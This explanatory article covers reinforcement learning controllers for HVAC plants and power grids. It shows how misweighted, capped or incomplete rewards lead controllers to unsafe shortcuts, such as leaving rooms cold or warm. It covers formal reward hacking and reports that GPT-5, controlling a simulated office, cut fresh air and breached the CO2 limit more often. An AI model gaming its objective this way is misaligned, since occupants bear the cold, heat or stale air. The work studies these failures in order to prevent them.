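# Unsafe shortcuts found by reinforcement learning controllers for buildings and power grids

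## How does reinforcement learning run a building or a power grid?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each, and gradually learns which ones bring the highest total. Researchers and companies have used it to control heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) in buildings, to schedule electricity use, and, mostly in simulation, to run power grids. The aim is nearly always to save energy or money. Mason and Grijalva (2019), in *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Building Energy Management*, report that buildings account for roughly 40% of the world's energy consumption, so cutting cooling bills by even a few percent is worthwhile.

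A controller that saves energy also has to keep people comfortable, protect the machinery and stay within the wires' ratings. Some learned controllers find an *unsafe shortcut*, a way to score well by breaking a limit the designers wanted kept, such as letting rooms go cold to save on heating.

### A chiller plant, every five minutes

Many large buildings cool their rooms with water. A chiller, essentially a big refrigerator, cools the water, and pumps send it to coils over which fans blow air from the rooms. The warmed water returns to the chiller, which moves the heat into a second loop of water that releases it outdoors through cooling towers. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes a learned controller for these systems. DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tested it at two real sites.

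Every five minutes, the controller receives the plant's *state*, which consists of 50 of the 176 available measurements, such as water temperatures, flow rates and which machines are running. It then outputs an *action* of 12 numbers, some of which set target temperatures and flows while others turn equipment on or off. The *reward* in this plant is the negative of the energy used over the five minutes. The *policy* is the learned rule for choosing an action from the state, and training changes the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

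They have to add up over time because buildings and water loops store heat, so a saving now can cost more later. The textbook quantity to maximise is the discounted sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after, and γ (the discount factor) is a number just below 1. The choice of γ matters more than it looks. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward one hour away keeps about 89% of its weight, and a reward one day away only about 6%. Harm that builds up slowly can all but vanish from the sum. Luo and colleagues used a fixed look-ahead window instead of discounting, partly because facility managers found it easier to understand.

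Their controller searches for an action by generating up to 100,000 candidate commands. For each one, neural networks predict how much energy the plant would use and whether any measurement would cross its limit. The controller discards the candidates predicted to cross a limit and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest. Sometimes it picks a candidate whose outcome is less certain in order to learn from the result, which is called *exploration*. Many other systems instead train a network to output the action directly.

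Exploration is awkward in a building full of people, so developers usually train the policy in a simulator first, as Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) explain in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*. Exploration on real equipment is also slow. Luo and colleagues, who had no simulator good enough for their plants, got only about 300 samples a day from a real plant. By contrast, in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained heat-pump controllers on 128 simulated copies of a house at once. Each training run took 1.2 million steps of 15 minutes, or about 34 years of simulated operation. However, a policy trained this way learns the simulated house, including any errors or omissions in the simulation.

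### What sits underneath the learned controller

A learned controller rarely operates a building's valves directly. The lowest level of the control system consists of *equipment loops*, small automatic controllers that each hold one quantity steady. The simplest is the on/off thermostat, which switches the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. A narrower gap between the two temperatures keeps the room steadier, but the equipment switches more often and wears faster. Most HVAC loops instead open a valve in proportion to the error, the difference between the measured value and its target, and add a correction if the error persists.

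A loop's *setpoint* is the value it is meant to hold, such as 7 °C for chilled water. The *building management system*, a network of computers, sends setpoints and schedules to the loops and collects the sensor readings. Supervisory control sits above this system and chooses the setpoints and operating modes. According to *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026), it works on a timescale of minutes to hours, while the loops below track the setpoints.

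Supervisory control is a natural place for a learned policy, but Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues also describe policies that only adjust the tuning of an existing control loop, and policies that replace the loop and drive the valve or fan directly. When a policy takes over more of the control, engineers have to rebuild more of the old protection around it. In Luo and colleagues' plants, the building management system ran its own safety checks on each action and could alter it before it reached the equipment, so the equipment did not always do what the policy commanded.

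Without a learned policy, supervisory control usually means a *rule-based controller*, a set of if-then rules that engineers write by hand. One ventilation system in Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues' review opens its damper to 45% while carbon dioxide is at or below 750 parts per million, to 70% between 750 and 900, and fully above 900. A margin of 100 parts per million on the way down keeps the damper from switching repeatedly between positions. *ThermoLLM* (2026) calls rule-based control the most common practical baseline because it is simple, readable and easy to install. But nobody can write good rules for every combination of weather, load and worn equipment. The savings published for learned controllers depend heavily on how much effort engineers put into the baseline. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* notes that the baseline is often just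 a fixed setpoint, which a learned controller may beat without beating a decent rule.

The other main alternative is *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans ahead with an explicit model of the building. Liebeskind and colleagues' version represents the house as five temperatures linked by thermal resistances. Every 15 minutes, it uses the weather forecast to find the cheapest heating plan for the next 24 hours, then carries out only the first 15 minutes of that plan. Engineers can write a comfort limit into the planning problem, but the limit holds in the real building only as far as the model and the forecasts are accurate. Somebody also has to build and maintain the model, and Luo and colleagues give the cost of detailed physical models as one reason to prefer reinforcement learning.

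### Limits and levers on a power grid

State, action and reward also apply to the power grid, but the limits and the ways to stay within them are different. A transmission grid connects generators to loads (the users of electricity) through high-voltage lines that meet at substations. Current heats a line, and the line's *thermal limit* is the most current it can carry safely. Researchers often express a line's loading as a ratio, where 1 is the limit. According to *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a line that stays overloaded may be disconnected. Its current then shifts to other lines and may overload those too. Operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single major component.

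Voltage must also stay within a band around its nominal value at every point of the network, because appliances and grid equipment can malfunction or suffer damage outside it. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so operators hold *reserves*, spare capacity they can use when a power station disconnects suddenly or demand jumps. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a suite of simulated grid tasks, records line overloads, voltage violations and reserve shortfalls as safety costs, separate from the reward. Mathematically, this set-up is called a constrained Markov decision process.

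When a line carries too much power, an operator can relieve it by changing how much the generators produce. This is called *redispatch*, or *curtailment* when it means cutting the output of wind or solar plants. It costs money and disrupts other companies' plans, and generators can change their output only at a limited rate.

*Topology control* changes the grid's connections and leaves the generators alone. An operator can switch a line out or rearrange a substation, where lines, generators and loads connect to heavy conductors called busbars. Moving some of these connections from one busbar to another sends the current along different routes. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) stresses that this is cheap, because the circuit breakers are already installed and many can survive tens of thousands of operations. But *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) notes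 an ongoing debate about how often operators can switch a component without wearing it out. The larger difficulty is the number of options. By *RL2Grid*'s count, a substation with seven connected elements has 55 possible rearrangements, and a single substation in its bigger grids can have more than 65,000. Human operators mostly rely on what has worked before, which helps to explain the interest in learned policies.

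RL2Grid, which Marchesini and colleagues built with grid operators, gives a practical example of such a policy. The state includes each generator's output, the demand at each load and the loading of each line. The policy acts every five minutes over a simulated month. Its reward is a weighted sum of a bonus for each step the grid keeps running, a term that rises with spare line capacity and falls with overloads, and a deduction for redispatch costs and energy losses. The run ends early if the grid fails to meet demand or splits into disconnected parts.

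The last thing a controller can adjust is customers' electricity use. In *demand response*, customers cut or reschedule their use when the grid needs it, usually for payment. Mason and Grijalva give the example of pausing the charging of an electric car for a few seconds or minutes. In one of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the policy decides how much of six flexible loads to cut and how much to postpone. It is rewarded for lowering network losses, and voltage violations are counted separately. An air conditioner can also take part by letting a building warm up for an hour, but someone then has to measure the occupants' discomfort.

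### Measuring discomfort

The usual limit is a *comfort band*, a range of acceptable indoor temperatures that may widen when the building is empty. Liebeskind and colleagues centred theirs on 22.5 °C. Depending on the test run, it extended between 0.5 and 3 °C either side during occupied hours, and between 3 and 10 °C at other times.

Researchers add up departures from the band in *kelvin-hours* (K h), where 1 K h is one degree outside the band for one hour. A room 2 degrees too cold for three hours scores 6 K h, the same as a room 6 degrees too cold for one hour, though most people would find the second much worse. *Core KPI Specification and Calculation*, from the International Building Performance Simulation Association (IBPSA), defines the measures for BOPTEST, a widely used set of simulated buildings on which researchers compare controllers. Its discomfort figure is an average over all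 the zones of a building, which can hide discomfort concentrated in a few of them. If one zone in ten collects 10 K h and the others none, the result is 1 K h per zone. The document also defines a similar measure of air quality, based on how far and for how long carbon dioxide exceeds a threshold.

*Predicted percentage dissatisfied* (PPD) is the percentage of people likely to feel too warm or too cool, as defined in the current international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025). It is calculated from the predicted mean vote, which estimates how people would rate their warmth on average, on a seven-point scale from cold (−3) to hot (+3). The predicted vote depends on air temperature, the radiant temperature of surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity.

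PPD can be inaccurate. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) compared predicted votes with the answers of people in real buildings, using more than 56,000 records. The prediction matched the person's own answer 34% of the time. Where the formula predicted "cold", the average occupant felt only slightly cool. The errors mostly overstated discomfort, so a high PPD in a controller study does not prove that the occupants would have complained. A controller can still break the PPD limit its designers chose.

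Either measure can go into the reward. In Liebeskind and colleagues' simplest version the reward at each step is

r = −(energy) − w × (kelvins outside the band)

where w is the *penalty weight*, which sets how much a degree of discomfort costs relative to energy. A small w buys savings with discomfort, and a large w does the reverse.

### Shortcut, accepted trade-off, or failure in unfamiliar conditions

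If the log shows a room well outside its comfort band, the log alone is not enough to determine why. The cause matters because different causes need very different fixes.

An unsafe shortcut may be a true exploit of the reward. If the chiller plant's reward, which is energy use with a minus sign, were the only condition, the best possible score would be zero, and the policy would reach it by switching the plant off and letting the building heat up. The policy would have correctly maximised a reward that included no limit on temperature. Luo and colleagues prevented this by imposing limits separately from the reward, 59 on commands and 24 on measurements. More training of the same sort will not remove such an exploit and may well make the policy better at it.

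An accepted trade-off can look the same as an unsafe shortcut in the log. Luo and colleagues knew that some measurements would occasionally go outside their limits, and they permitted small violations. If the water runs slightly too warm for a few minutes within that allowance, the controller is doing what its owners agreed to. The allowance may be too large, but the owners are responsible for agreeing to it.

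Failure in unfamiliar conditions differs from a shortcut because it doesn't increase the policy's reward. Temperature sensors in the chiller plants drifted over the months, and when a technician recalibrated one, its readings jumped. A policy trained on the old readings could respond wrongly to the new ones and let the building get too warm, perhaps while using more energy as well. In such cases the reward may be sound, and the remedy is to train on more varied data or switch to a conventional controller when the readings look unusual.

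Real cases are sometimes hard to classify as either trade-offs or unsafe shortcuts, usually because of the penalty weight. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that counted 68 reward designs whose weights were chosen by trial and error. A researcher who tries a few weights and keeps the one with the best savings has, in a sense, accepted the discomfort that comes with it, but it is hard to call that a trade-off if nobody checked how cold the rooms got.

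## Why can breaking a limit be the controller's best move?

The usual reward combines a penalty for discomfort with other penalties, such as one for energy use, and training looks for the policy with the lowest total penalty. If letting the house get a degree colder raises the discomfort penalty by less than it lowers the energy penalty, the best policy under that reward is to let the house get cold.

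### A house that scores best unheated

In a simplified example, a house loses 0.2 kW of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. Its heat pump delivers 3 units of heat per unit of electricity, so keeping the house one degree cooler saves 0.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.067 kWh of electricity an hour. It is 0 °C outside, and the designers want at least 20 °C indoors. The example leaves out sunshine and body heat and assumes the indoor temperature has settled.

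Holding the house at 20 °C takes 1.33 kWh an hour and violates no limit, so the hourly reward is −1.33. With the heat pump off, the house cools to 0 °C, 20 degrees below the limit. At a penalty weight of 0.05 kWh per K h, the hourly reward is then −(20 × 0.05) = −1.0, so leaving the house unheated scores better. At a weight of 0.10, it is −2.0, and holding the limit is best.

For a house v degrees below the limit, with penalty weight w, the hourly cost is

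1.33 + (w − 0.067) × v

Each degree of cold lowers the score when w is above 0.067 and raises it, all the way down to the outdoor temperature, when w is below 0.067. If a designer cuts the weight from 0.07 to 0.06 to make the house slightly cooler, the controller will stop heating it altogether.

Weather and stored heat make this switch less sharp in a real building, but Liebeskind and colleagues found it in their simulated house too. At low discomfort weights, never heating was the best plan under the objective, and it caused 2,390 K h of discomfort in two weeks. The fault was in the objective rather than the learning, because model predictive control, which does no trial-and-error learning, left the heating off over a wider range of weights than the learned policies did.

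The break-even weight also depends on the weather. Suppose a hard frost forces the house onto an electric heater that gives one unit of heat per unit of electricity. Keeping the house one degree colder then saves 0.2 kWh an hour, and a weight of 0.10 is no longer enough to deter the controller from doing so. The penalty therefore fails when people most need heating. If the reward counts money instead of energy, a jump in the electricity price has the same effect.

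Some designers square the violation, so that large departures cost much more than small ones. With a weight of 0.10 on the squared violation, the hourly cost becomes

1.33 − 0.067v + 0.10v²

Turning the heating off would now add a penalty of 40, so the policy keeps it on. But letting the house fall the first tenth of a degree below the limit saves 0.0067 kWh and adds a penalty of only 0.001. Further cooling improves the policy's score until the extra saving equals the extra penalty, at 0.067 = 2 × 0.10 × v, or v = 0.33. The house therefore stays at about 19.67 °C. Doubling the penalty weight halves the gap, but no finite weight eliminates it. Few occupants would notice a third of a degree, although it adds up to 112 K h in two weeks. Designers who want the house to settle at 20 °C can start the penalty at 20.33 °C.

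### Why the weights are usually guesses

A house that leaks heat twice as fast has a break-even weight twice as high, so a weight that protects one building can be too low for another. Researchers have not agreed on a method for choosing the weight. The 68 trial-and-error reward designs that Liebeskind and colleagues cite come from Togashi's *Reward function design in reinforcement learning for HVAC Control* (December 2025), which reviewed 79 studies. *PIRS* (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026) also cites Togashi's review for the point that most of these designs are specific to one problem and rarely transfer to other building types or climates.

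*Building2Building* (2026), a large benchmark for building control, divides each term of the reward by a constant that depends on the building type and on how a baseline policy performs. This makes the weights more comparable between buildings, but somebody still has to decide how much energy a degree of comfort is worth. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model* (2026) points out that even an exactly computed simulation can reinforce the wrong preference if the weights encode the wrong trade-off.

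*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), a general study of faulty rewards, calls this *misweighting*, meaning that the reward contains the right things in the wrong proportions. It distinguishes this from rewards that measure the wrong quantity and rewards that measure the right quantity over too small an area. Both of those faults also occur in building controllers, and a larger weight does not fix them.

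### Limits missing from the reward

The simplest omission is to leave out temperature. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated chiller plant built at DeepMind and a series of tasks for learning algorithms, starting with toy problems. The reward is 1 when the plant uses no power and falls towards 0 as power use rises. In the easiest task, the policy chooses how many chillers to run and nothing limits the temperature, so the optimal policy is to run none. All three learning algorithms found this policy, taking about 100 training steps when the only choice was between no chiller and one. In another task, the policy sets the temperature of the water leaving the chiller, and the best choice is the highest available, 75 °F (24 °C), which would hardly cool an office. The default is 48 °F (9 °C).

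These are deliberate exercises with known answers, so it was expected that the policy would switch everything off. That was much easier to learn than cooling the building efficiently. In the harder version, the run ends if the policy picks zero or three chillers, and the chilled water has to stay within a temperature range. The best policy then runs one or two chillers depending on the weather, and only one of the three algorithms learned it.

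Ending the run works as a punishment here because the reward is always positive, so a policy that ends the run early loses future reward. More commonly, the reward is the negative of energy use, and every further step lowers the total. Ending the run would then stop the losses, so breaking the limit could become the best move again unless the designers add a large final penalty.

Most real designs include temperature but leave out something less obvious. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning Applications* lists indoor air quality among the things earlier work ignored. Bringing in fresh air takes energy to run the fans and, in winter, to heat the air. If the reward counts energy and temperature but not indoor carbon dioxide, closing the ventilation damper improves the score.

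Reward functions also often leave out equipment wear. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, observe that most studies reward only comfort and energy cost, so a policy can score very well while switching a heat pump's compressor on and off more than real hardware could stand. They added a charge of 1.33 cents per start, which is the €2,000 cost of a compressor divided by its roughly 150,000 rated starts. One of their learned policies then never switched the compressor off, so it recorded no starts.

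However, Ahmed and colleagues' formula counted the compressor as running at anything above 0.1% of its capacity, a threshold they acknowledge is permissive. They put the lowest stable setting of a real variable-speed compressor at 10 to 20%. In the milder of the two tests, the policy's average command was just under 10%, so a real machine would have had to switch off at least some of the time. Part of the perfect score therefore came from the new penalty's low threshold.

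### Penalties that stop counting

A reward can include the right limit but apply it only some of the time. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (Li and Zhang, 2026) studied a widely available simulation of a two-storey Californian office building. The simulation's comfort penalty is zero whenever the building is unoccupied, whatever the temperature. Energy and carbon together make up 80% of the reward's weight, and comfort makes up 20%.

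Letting an empty building cool down is ordinary good practice. It becomes an unsafe shortcut if the owners also wanted to keep the pipes from freezing, or if the rooms are still cold when people arrive. Training should correct the second problem because discomfort in the morning counts in the reward, but only if the policy accounts for rewards far enough ahead to start heating in time.

The controller in this simulation could not plan far ahead. The simulator applied a discount factor of 0.9 at each five-minute step, and the training software applied another of 0.99. The combined factor of 0.891 cut the effective planning horizon to 46 minutes, from the 8.3 hours that 0.99 alone would give. A penalty one hour ahead kept 25% of its weight, and one three hours ahead kept less than 2%. If the building needs three hours to warm up, the morning's discomfort has almost no influence on the decision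 to start heating.

Li and Zhang corrected the factor and found that the daily energy cost barely changed under the default weights. When they also doubled the comfort weight, the policy started heating early and the cost rose to $38.49 a day, against $37.18 for the default. Looking further ahead helped comfort only when the reward gave comfort enough weight. None of their tests produced comfort violations, but this doesn't show that the policy would avoid them in January, because the tests simulated a mild summer day on which even the lowest heating settings kept the rooms comfortable.

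A penalty can also stop growing once the temperature is far enough from the target. One design that Zaregarizi and Yavari tested gives full marks for comfort at 21 °C, and the marks fall in a straight line to zero at 5 degrees above or below. Further cold does not lower the score. In the worked example, capping the penalty at 5 degrees makes leaving the house unheated the best choice again, even at a weight of 0.10, because turning the heating off now reduces the reward by 0.5 an hour, while holding 20 °C still reduces it by 1.33.

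### Measurements that miss the problem

Sometimes the reward contains a comfort term that the controller can hardly affect. The main design in *PIRS* calculated comfort from the predicted mean vote, the standard formula for how warm people feel. The simulated buildings did not supply an indoor temperature, so *PIRS* used the outdoor temperature instead. Air speed, activity and clothing were set in advance. Heating or cooling a room would therefore have changed the comfort score little, if at all, so comfort gave the controller almost no reason to do it.

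This reward still beat an energy-only reward on cost and peak demand. The improvement may come from its term for electricity price or carbon, which the policy could influence and the energy-only reward lacked. The comfort formula is unlikely to explain it.

Measuring only part of comfort leaves a smaller gap in the penalty. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) measures comfort by air temperature alone, because its test system had no sensors for humidity and air speed, which a fuller comfort model needs. The controller therefore incurs no penalty for a muggy room at 25 °C.

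The same design adds up how many degrees each of eight zones is outside a band of 20 to 26 °C. This total can hide one very cold room, just as an average over zones can. Because the penalty is linear, each room has its own break-even weight, and the best policy may be to leave a draughty corner room too cold while keeping the others comfortable. Squaring the violations, as *Building2Building* does, makes one room 8 degrees too cold count eight times as much as eight rooms 1 degree too cold.

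Averages over time can hide severe breaches too. A building that is 20 degrees too cold for one hour in every 200 has an average violation of a tenth of a degree. Training methods that treat comfort as a constraint can have the same weakness. Liebeskind and colleagues note that the usual version limits the expected total violation, not the violation at each step.

### Errors in the simulator

If a simulated house holds its heat longer than the real one, a policy trained on it will learn to switch the heating off too early. Training makes such errors more harmful because it searches for policies that score well, and a policy can score well by exploiting an error that understates how much heating the house needs. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, whose work on reward hacking is discussed below, mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator.

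There is less evidence for buildings. *Counter-Dyna* (2026) warns of bias in building models learned from data, and finds that the bias gets worse when the model also has to predict prices and weather. This shows a risk, but not that a policy has exploited it. Such exploitation would also be hard to spot in a real building. If a policy exploits the reward in simulation, the predicted savings may not appear on site, and this would look like an ordinary failure in unfamiliar conditions.

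### When is a reward hackable?

Researchers call the general problem *reward hacking*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. They compare the true reward, which captures what the designers want, with a proxy, which is the reward used in training. J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

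J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

A true reward and its proxy form a hackable pair if changing from some policy π′ to another policy π improves the training score but makes the real outcome worse. Suppose the designers of the heated house want a weight of 0.10 but train with 0.05. Let π be leaving the heat pump off and π′ be holding 20 °C. Under the true reward, π gets −2.0 and π′ gets −1.33. Under the proxy, π gets −1.0 and π′ still gets −1.33, so the two rewards are a hackable pair.

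Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every pair of proxy and true rewards is hackable. If the policy can be any rule, including one that picks actions partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Leaving out a limit or getting a weight slightly wrong is normally enough to make a reward hackable.

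This warning is weaker than it sounds, because a hackable reward can still lead to the right policy. Suppose the designers cautiously train with a weight of 0.20. A house at 19 °C then gets a penalty of 1.37 under the true reward and 1.47 under the proxy, while a house at 21 °C gets 1.40 under both. The true reward ranks 19 °C above 21 °C and the proxy ranks them the other way round, so the pair is hackable. But the best policy under both is to hold 20 °C, and nobody gets cold. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and say that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Their proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, which a building with continuously varying temperatures fits only approximately, and a true reward, which building owners seldom write down.

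If the policy must instead come from a fixed, finite list, useful proxies that are not hackable always exist, although the designers may not have picked one. This gives some theoretical support for letting a controller choose among a few approved schedules rather than set every valve freely.

Good results early in training are not very reassuring either. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

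*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that is easier to use on a building. Optimising a plausible proxy counts as reward hacking if it leaves the true reward lower than a base policy's. The base policy can be the building's existing rule-based controller. Compared with an ordinary thermostat, the controller that left the house unheated was reward hacking, because its true reward was far lower. The controller trained with a weight of 0.20 was not.

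The answer depends on how good the conventional controller was. In Liebeskind and colleagues' simulated house, that controller had no forecast of when the comfort band would tighten, and half of its 59 K h of discomfort fell in the two hours after the band changed. A learned policy could cause less discomfort than this and still leave people cold in the morning.

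## Which limits have controllers broken in simulated buildings?

In realistic building simulations, the clearest cases of learned controllers breaking a limit for gain involve temperature. There is less evidence on stale air and equipment wear, and almost none on humidity or hot-water hygiene. Several learned controllers broke limits less often than the conventional control they replaced.

### A data centre kept slightly too warm

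*An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, 2024) compared learned and rule-based controllers in Sinergym, an open-source framework that runs the US Department of Energy's EnergyPlus simulator. One test building was a two-zone, single-storey data centre of 491 m². Every 15 minutes, the controller chose a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone. The temperature limit was 18 to 27 °C, the range that ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, recommends for data centres. The reward gave equal weight to power use and to the number of degrees outside the range.

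The team trained three standard learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) for 20 simulated years each in three climates. The rule-based controller corrected its setpoints one degree at a time, depending on whether each zone was within the range. The table lists each controller's average power use and the share of the year it spent outside the range.

| Controller | Cool climate | Mixed climate | Hot climate |
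|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 6.62 kW, 0.003% | 17.55 kW, 0.003% | 25.64 kW, 0.003% |
| TD3 | 6.25 kW, 29.9% | 16.85 kW, 17.3% | 24.02 kW, 14.9% |
| SAC | 6.93 kW, 4.8% | 18.38 kW, 7.3% | 25.45 kW, 13.2% |
| PPO | 8.04 kW, 2.0% | 18.89 kW, 1.8% | 26.86 kW, 6.7% |

TD3 was the only algorithm that earned more reward than the rule-based controller, and it did so in all three climates while using 4 to 6% less power. In the hot climate it saved about 14 MWh over the year, but the data centre spent about 1,300 hours outside its temperature range. With the rule-based controller, it was outside that range for roughly 15 minutes a year.

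In the hot climate, TD3 saved cooling energy by keeping the rooms close to the 27 °C limit, and they often drifted above it. The breaches were small, never more than 0.7 °C, and the temperature never fell below the range.

The published averages show that TD3 lost little reward by leaving the range. The rule-based controller almost never left it, so nearly all of its penalty came from power use, at about 0.05 per kilowatt. At that rate, TD3's lower power use in the hot climate raised its reward by about 0.081, while its time outside the range lowered it by only about 0.015. In the cool climate, the gain was about 0.018 and the loss about 0.013, so breaking the limit brought only a small net gain.

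Whether this was an unsafe shortcut depends on how firm the limit was. Manjavacas and colleagues chose the range to protect the equipment, and by that standard TD3 found a shortcut because the penalty was too small. An operator content with 27.7 °C could accept the same behaviour as a trade-off. ASHRAE's range applies to the air entering the servers, but the evaluation measured the air temperature of each zone as a whole, so it is also unclear how warm the air entering the servers became.

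In the cool and mixed climates, SAC and PPO both used more power than the rule-based controller and broke the limit more often. Copying that controller would have raised their reward, so they had failed to learn rather than found a shortcut.

Manjavacas and colleagues then retrained TD3 with comfort making up 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the reward's weight. Violations fell most between 25 and 50% and less after that, while power use generally rose. In the cool climate, a weight of 100% gave slightly more violations than 75%. Tests at intermediate weights gave similar results, and they concluded that the controller had reached a physical limit. That is hard to accept for this building, because the rule-based controller stayed in range nearly all year with the same equipment.

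A learned controller can save energy in a data centre while staying within the temperature range. In an earlier comparison by Biemann and colleagues, also in a two-zone data centre, SAC cut consumption by about 15% while keeping temperatures acceptable, according to Manjavacas and colleagues.

The type of neural network can also affect how often a controller breaks temperature limits. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) compares two learned controllers that had to keep a simulated building between 18 and 27 °C. The building was too warm for 9.3% of May and 2.2% of August with a standard network, compared with 3.3% and 0.2% with the new type. The new controller used slightly more power in July and August, so some of the standard network's apparent efficiency in those months came with warmer rooms.

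### An office that missed the change of season

Manjavacas and colleagues' other building was a five-zone office of 464 m². Its comfort band was 23 to 26 °C from June to September and 20 to 23.5 °C for the rest of the year. No learned controller beat the rules on reward, though SAC came closest. SAC used 0.6 to 7% less power than the rules, depending on the climate, but temperatures were outside the band for 28 to 33% of the year, against 26 to 30% under the rules.

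Both controllers did poorly, and the baseline's settings help explain its result. In summer, this rule-based controller did not start cooling until the office reached 29 °C, 3 degrees above the top of the comfort band, so it was bound to miss the band in hot weather.

The learned controllers missed the summer band for another reason. Manjavacas and colleagues found that SAC adapted badly when the band changed, and usually left the office below the summer minimum, by up to 2.4 °C in the mixed climate. Overcooling an office in summer normally wastes energy and makes people less comfortable, so this looks like another failure to learn. TD3 probably had the same trouble, because in the mixed climate it left the office outside the band for 33.4% of the year, exactly the share of the year from June to September.

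### Google's Smart Buildings Control Suite

In *The Smart Buildings Control Suite*, Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues (2024) released records from 11 real buildings and a simulator that researchers can fit to them. The main test building is the two-storey Californian office that Li and Zhang studied. The controller sets the temperatures of the heating water and the air supplied to the rooms.

Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues, in *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, trained one controller with SAC and one with another algorithm, DDPG, on two weeks of July weather. They scored −119.2 and −115.2, while the building's existing schedule scored −167.5. Both also beat the schedule in two-week tests from August to November. But the score combines comfort, energy and carbon, and the paper does not report them separately, so the improvement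 could have come with or without colder rooms.

The same paper also suggests that the existing schedule was inefficient. Even holding the building at fixed settings day and night, using the average of DDPG's commands over a whole week, scored better than the schedule.

Li and Zhang separated cost from comfort, but their mild July day did not test the comfort limit. SAC cut the daily energy cost by 9.9%, from $41.27 to $37.18, but holding both settings at their minimum cut it further, to $35.51. The learned controller had started from 1,440 recorded steps of the old schedule, which heated the water to 77 °C during working hours, and training never fully corrected the resulting bias. When Li and Zhang trained it without those records, the cost fell to $35.57.

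The organisers of a 2026 competition based on the suite anticipated several shortcuts. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) gives comfort 60% of the reward's weight, compared with 20% in Li and Zhang's default. The comfort penalty has no upper bound and grows with the square of the deviation once a room is more than 5 degrees outside its band. The organisers also supply the score of a policy that leaves everything off, so entrants can check whether theirs does better.

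The penalty for each zone depends on how many people are in it, so there is still no penalty however cold an empty building gets. Entrants have until 15 January 2027 to submit their controllers, which will then run for 30 days in each of 30 combinations of unfamiliar buildings and weather.

### Fresh air and carbon dioxide

*The Smart Buildings Control Suite* acknowledges that the suite's original reward leaves out indoor air quality, and suggests adding a term to the reward or a limit when the controller goes into use. In the competition, the simulator enforces minimum ventilation instead. Dampers stay at least 10% open, an air handler may recirculate at most 70% of its air, and a running air handler must maintain a minimum duct pressure.

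These rules are meant to stop a controller from saving energy by shutting off the air. They make that shortcut harder, but it may still exist, because the minimum pressure applies only while an air handler is running, and the controller can switch the handler off. On a mild day, the rooms might stay comfortable without it, and the reward does not account for carbon dioxide.

*A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* (2026) keeps air quality out of the reward altogether. Its reward depends only on the squared difference between the air temperature and its setpoint. A separate rule calculates how much fresh air the occupants need:

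fresh air = (CO₂ breathed out per person × number of people) ÷ (CO₂ limit − outdoor CO₂)

Each person needs about 34 m³ of fresh air an hour to keep carbon dioxide within a limit of 1,000 parts per million, assuming each breathes out 20 litres of it an hour and the outdoor level is 420 parts per million. The system supplies the larger of this amount and the learned controller's output. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* presents this as an alternative to weighting. The design prevents the breach in principle, but the reward does not count energy, so cutting fresh air would have gained the controller little.

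The clearest breach of an air-quality limit came from GPT-5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, which had no reward to exploit. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) tested it and other controllers in a simulated four-zone office in Tokyo over five summer days. GPT-5 chose the damper, valve and fan commands from written instructions, which included the comfort band, the carbon dioxide limit of 1,000 parts per million and the energy used by bringing in outdoor air. It used 6.8 to 7.4% less electricity than the baseline, but it brought in less outdoor air and stayed within the carbon dioxide limit less often.

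The baseline followed ASHRAE's Guideline 36, a set of published control rules for efficient ventilation and air conditioning. A TD3 controller trained in the same simulation used 4.5% less electricity than this baseline and stayed within both the temperature and carbon dioxide limits more often. The controller that saved less energy therefore gave the occupants better air, and ranking the two by electricity alone would not have shown this.

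### Learned controllers against Guideline 36

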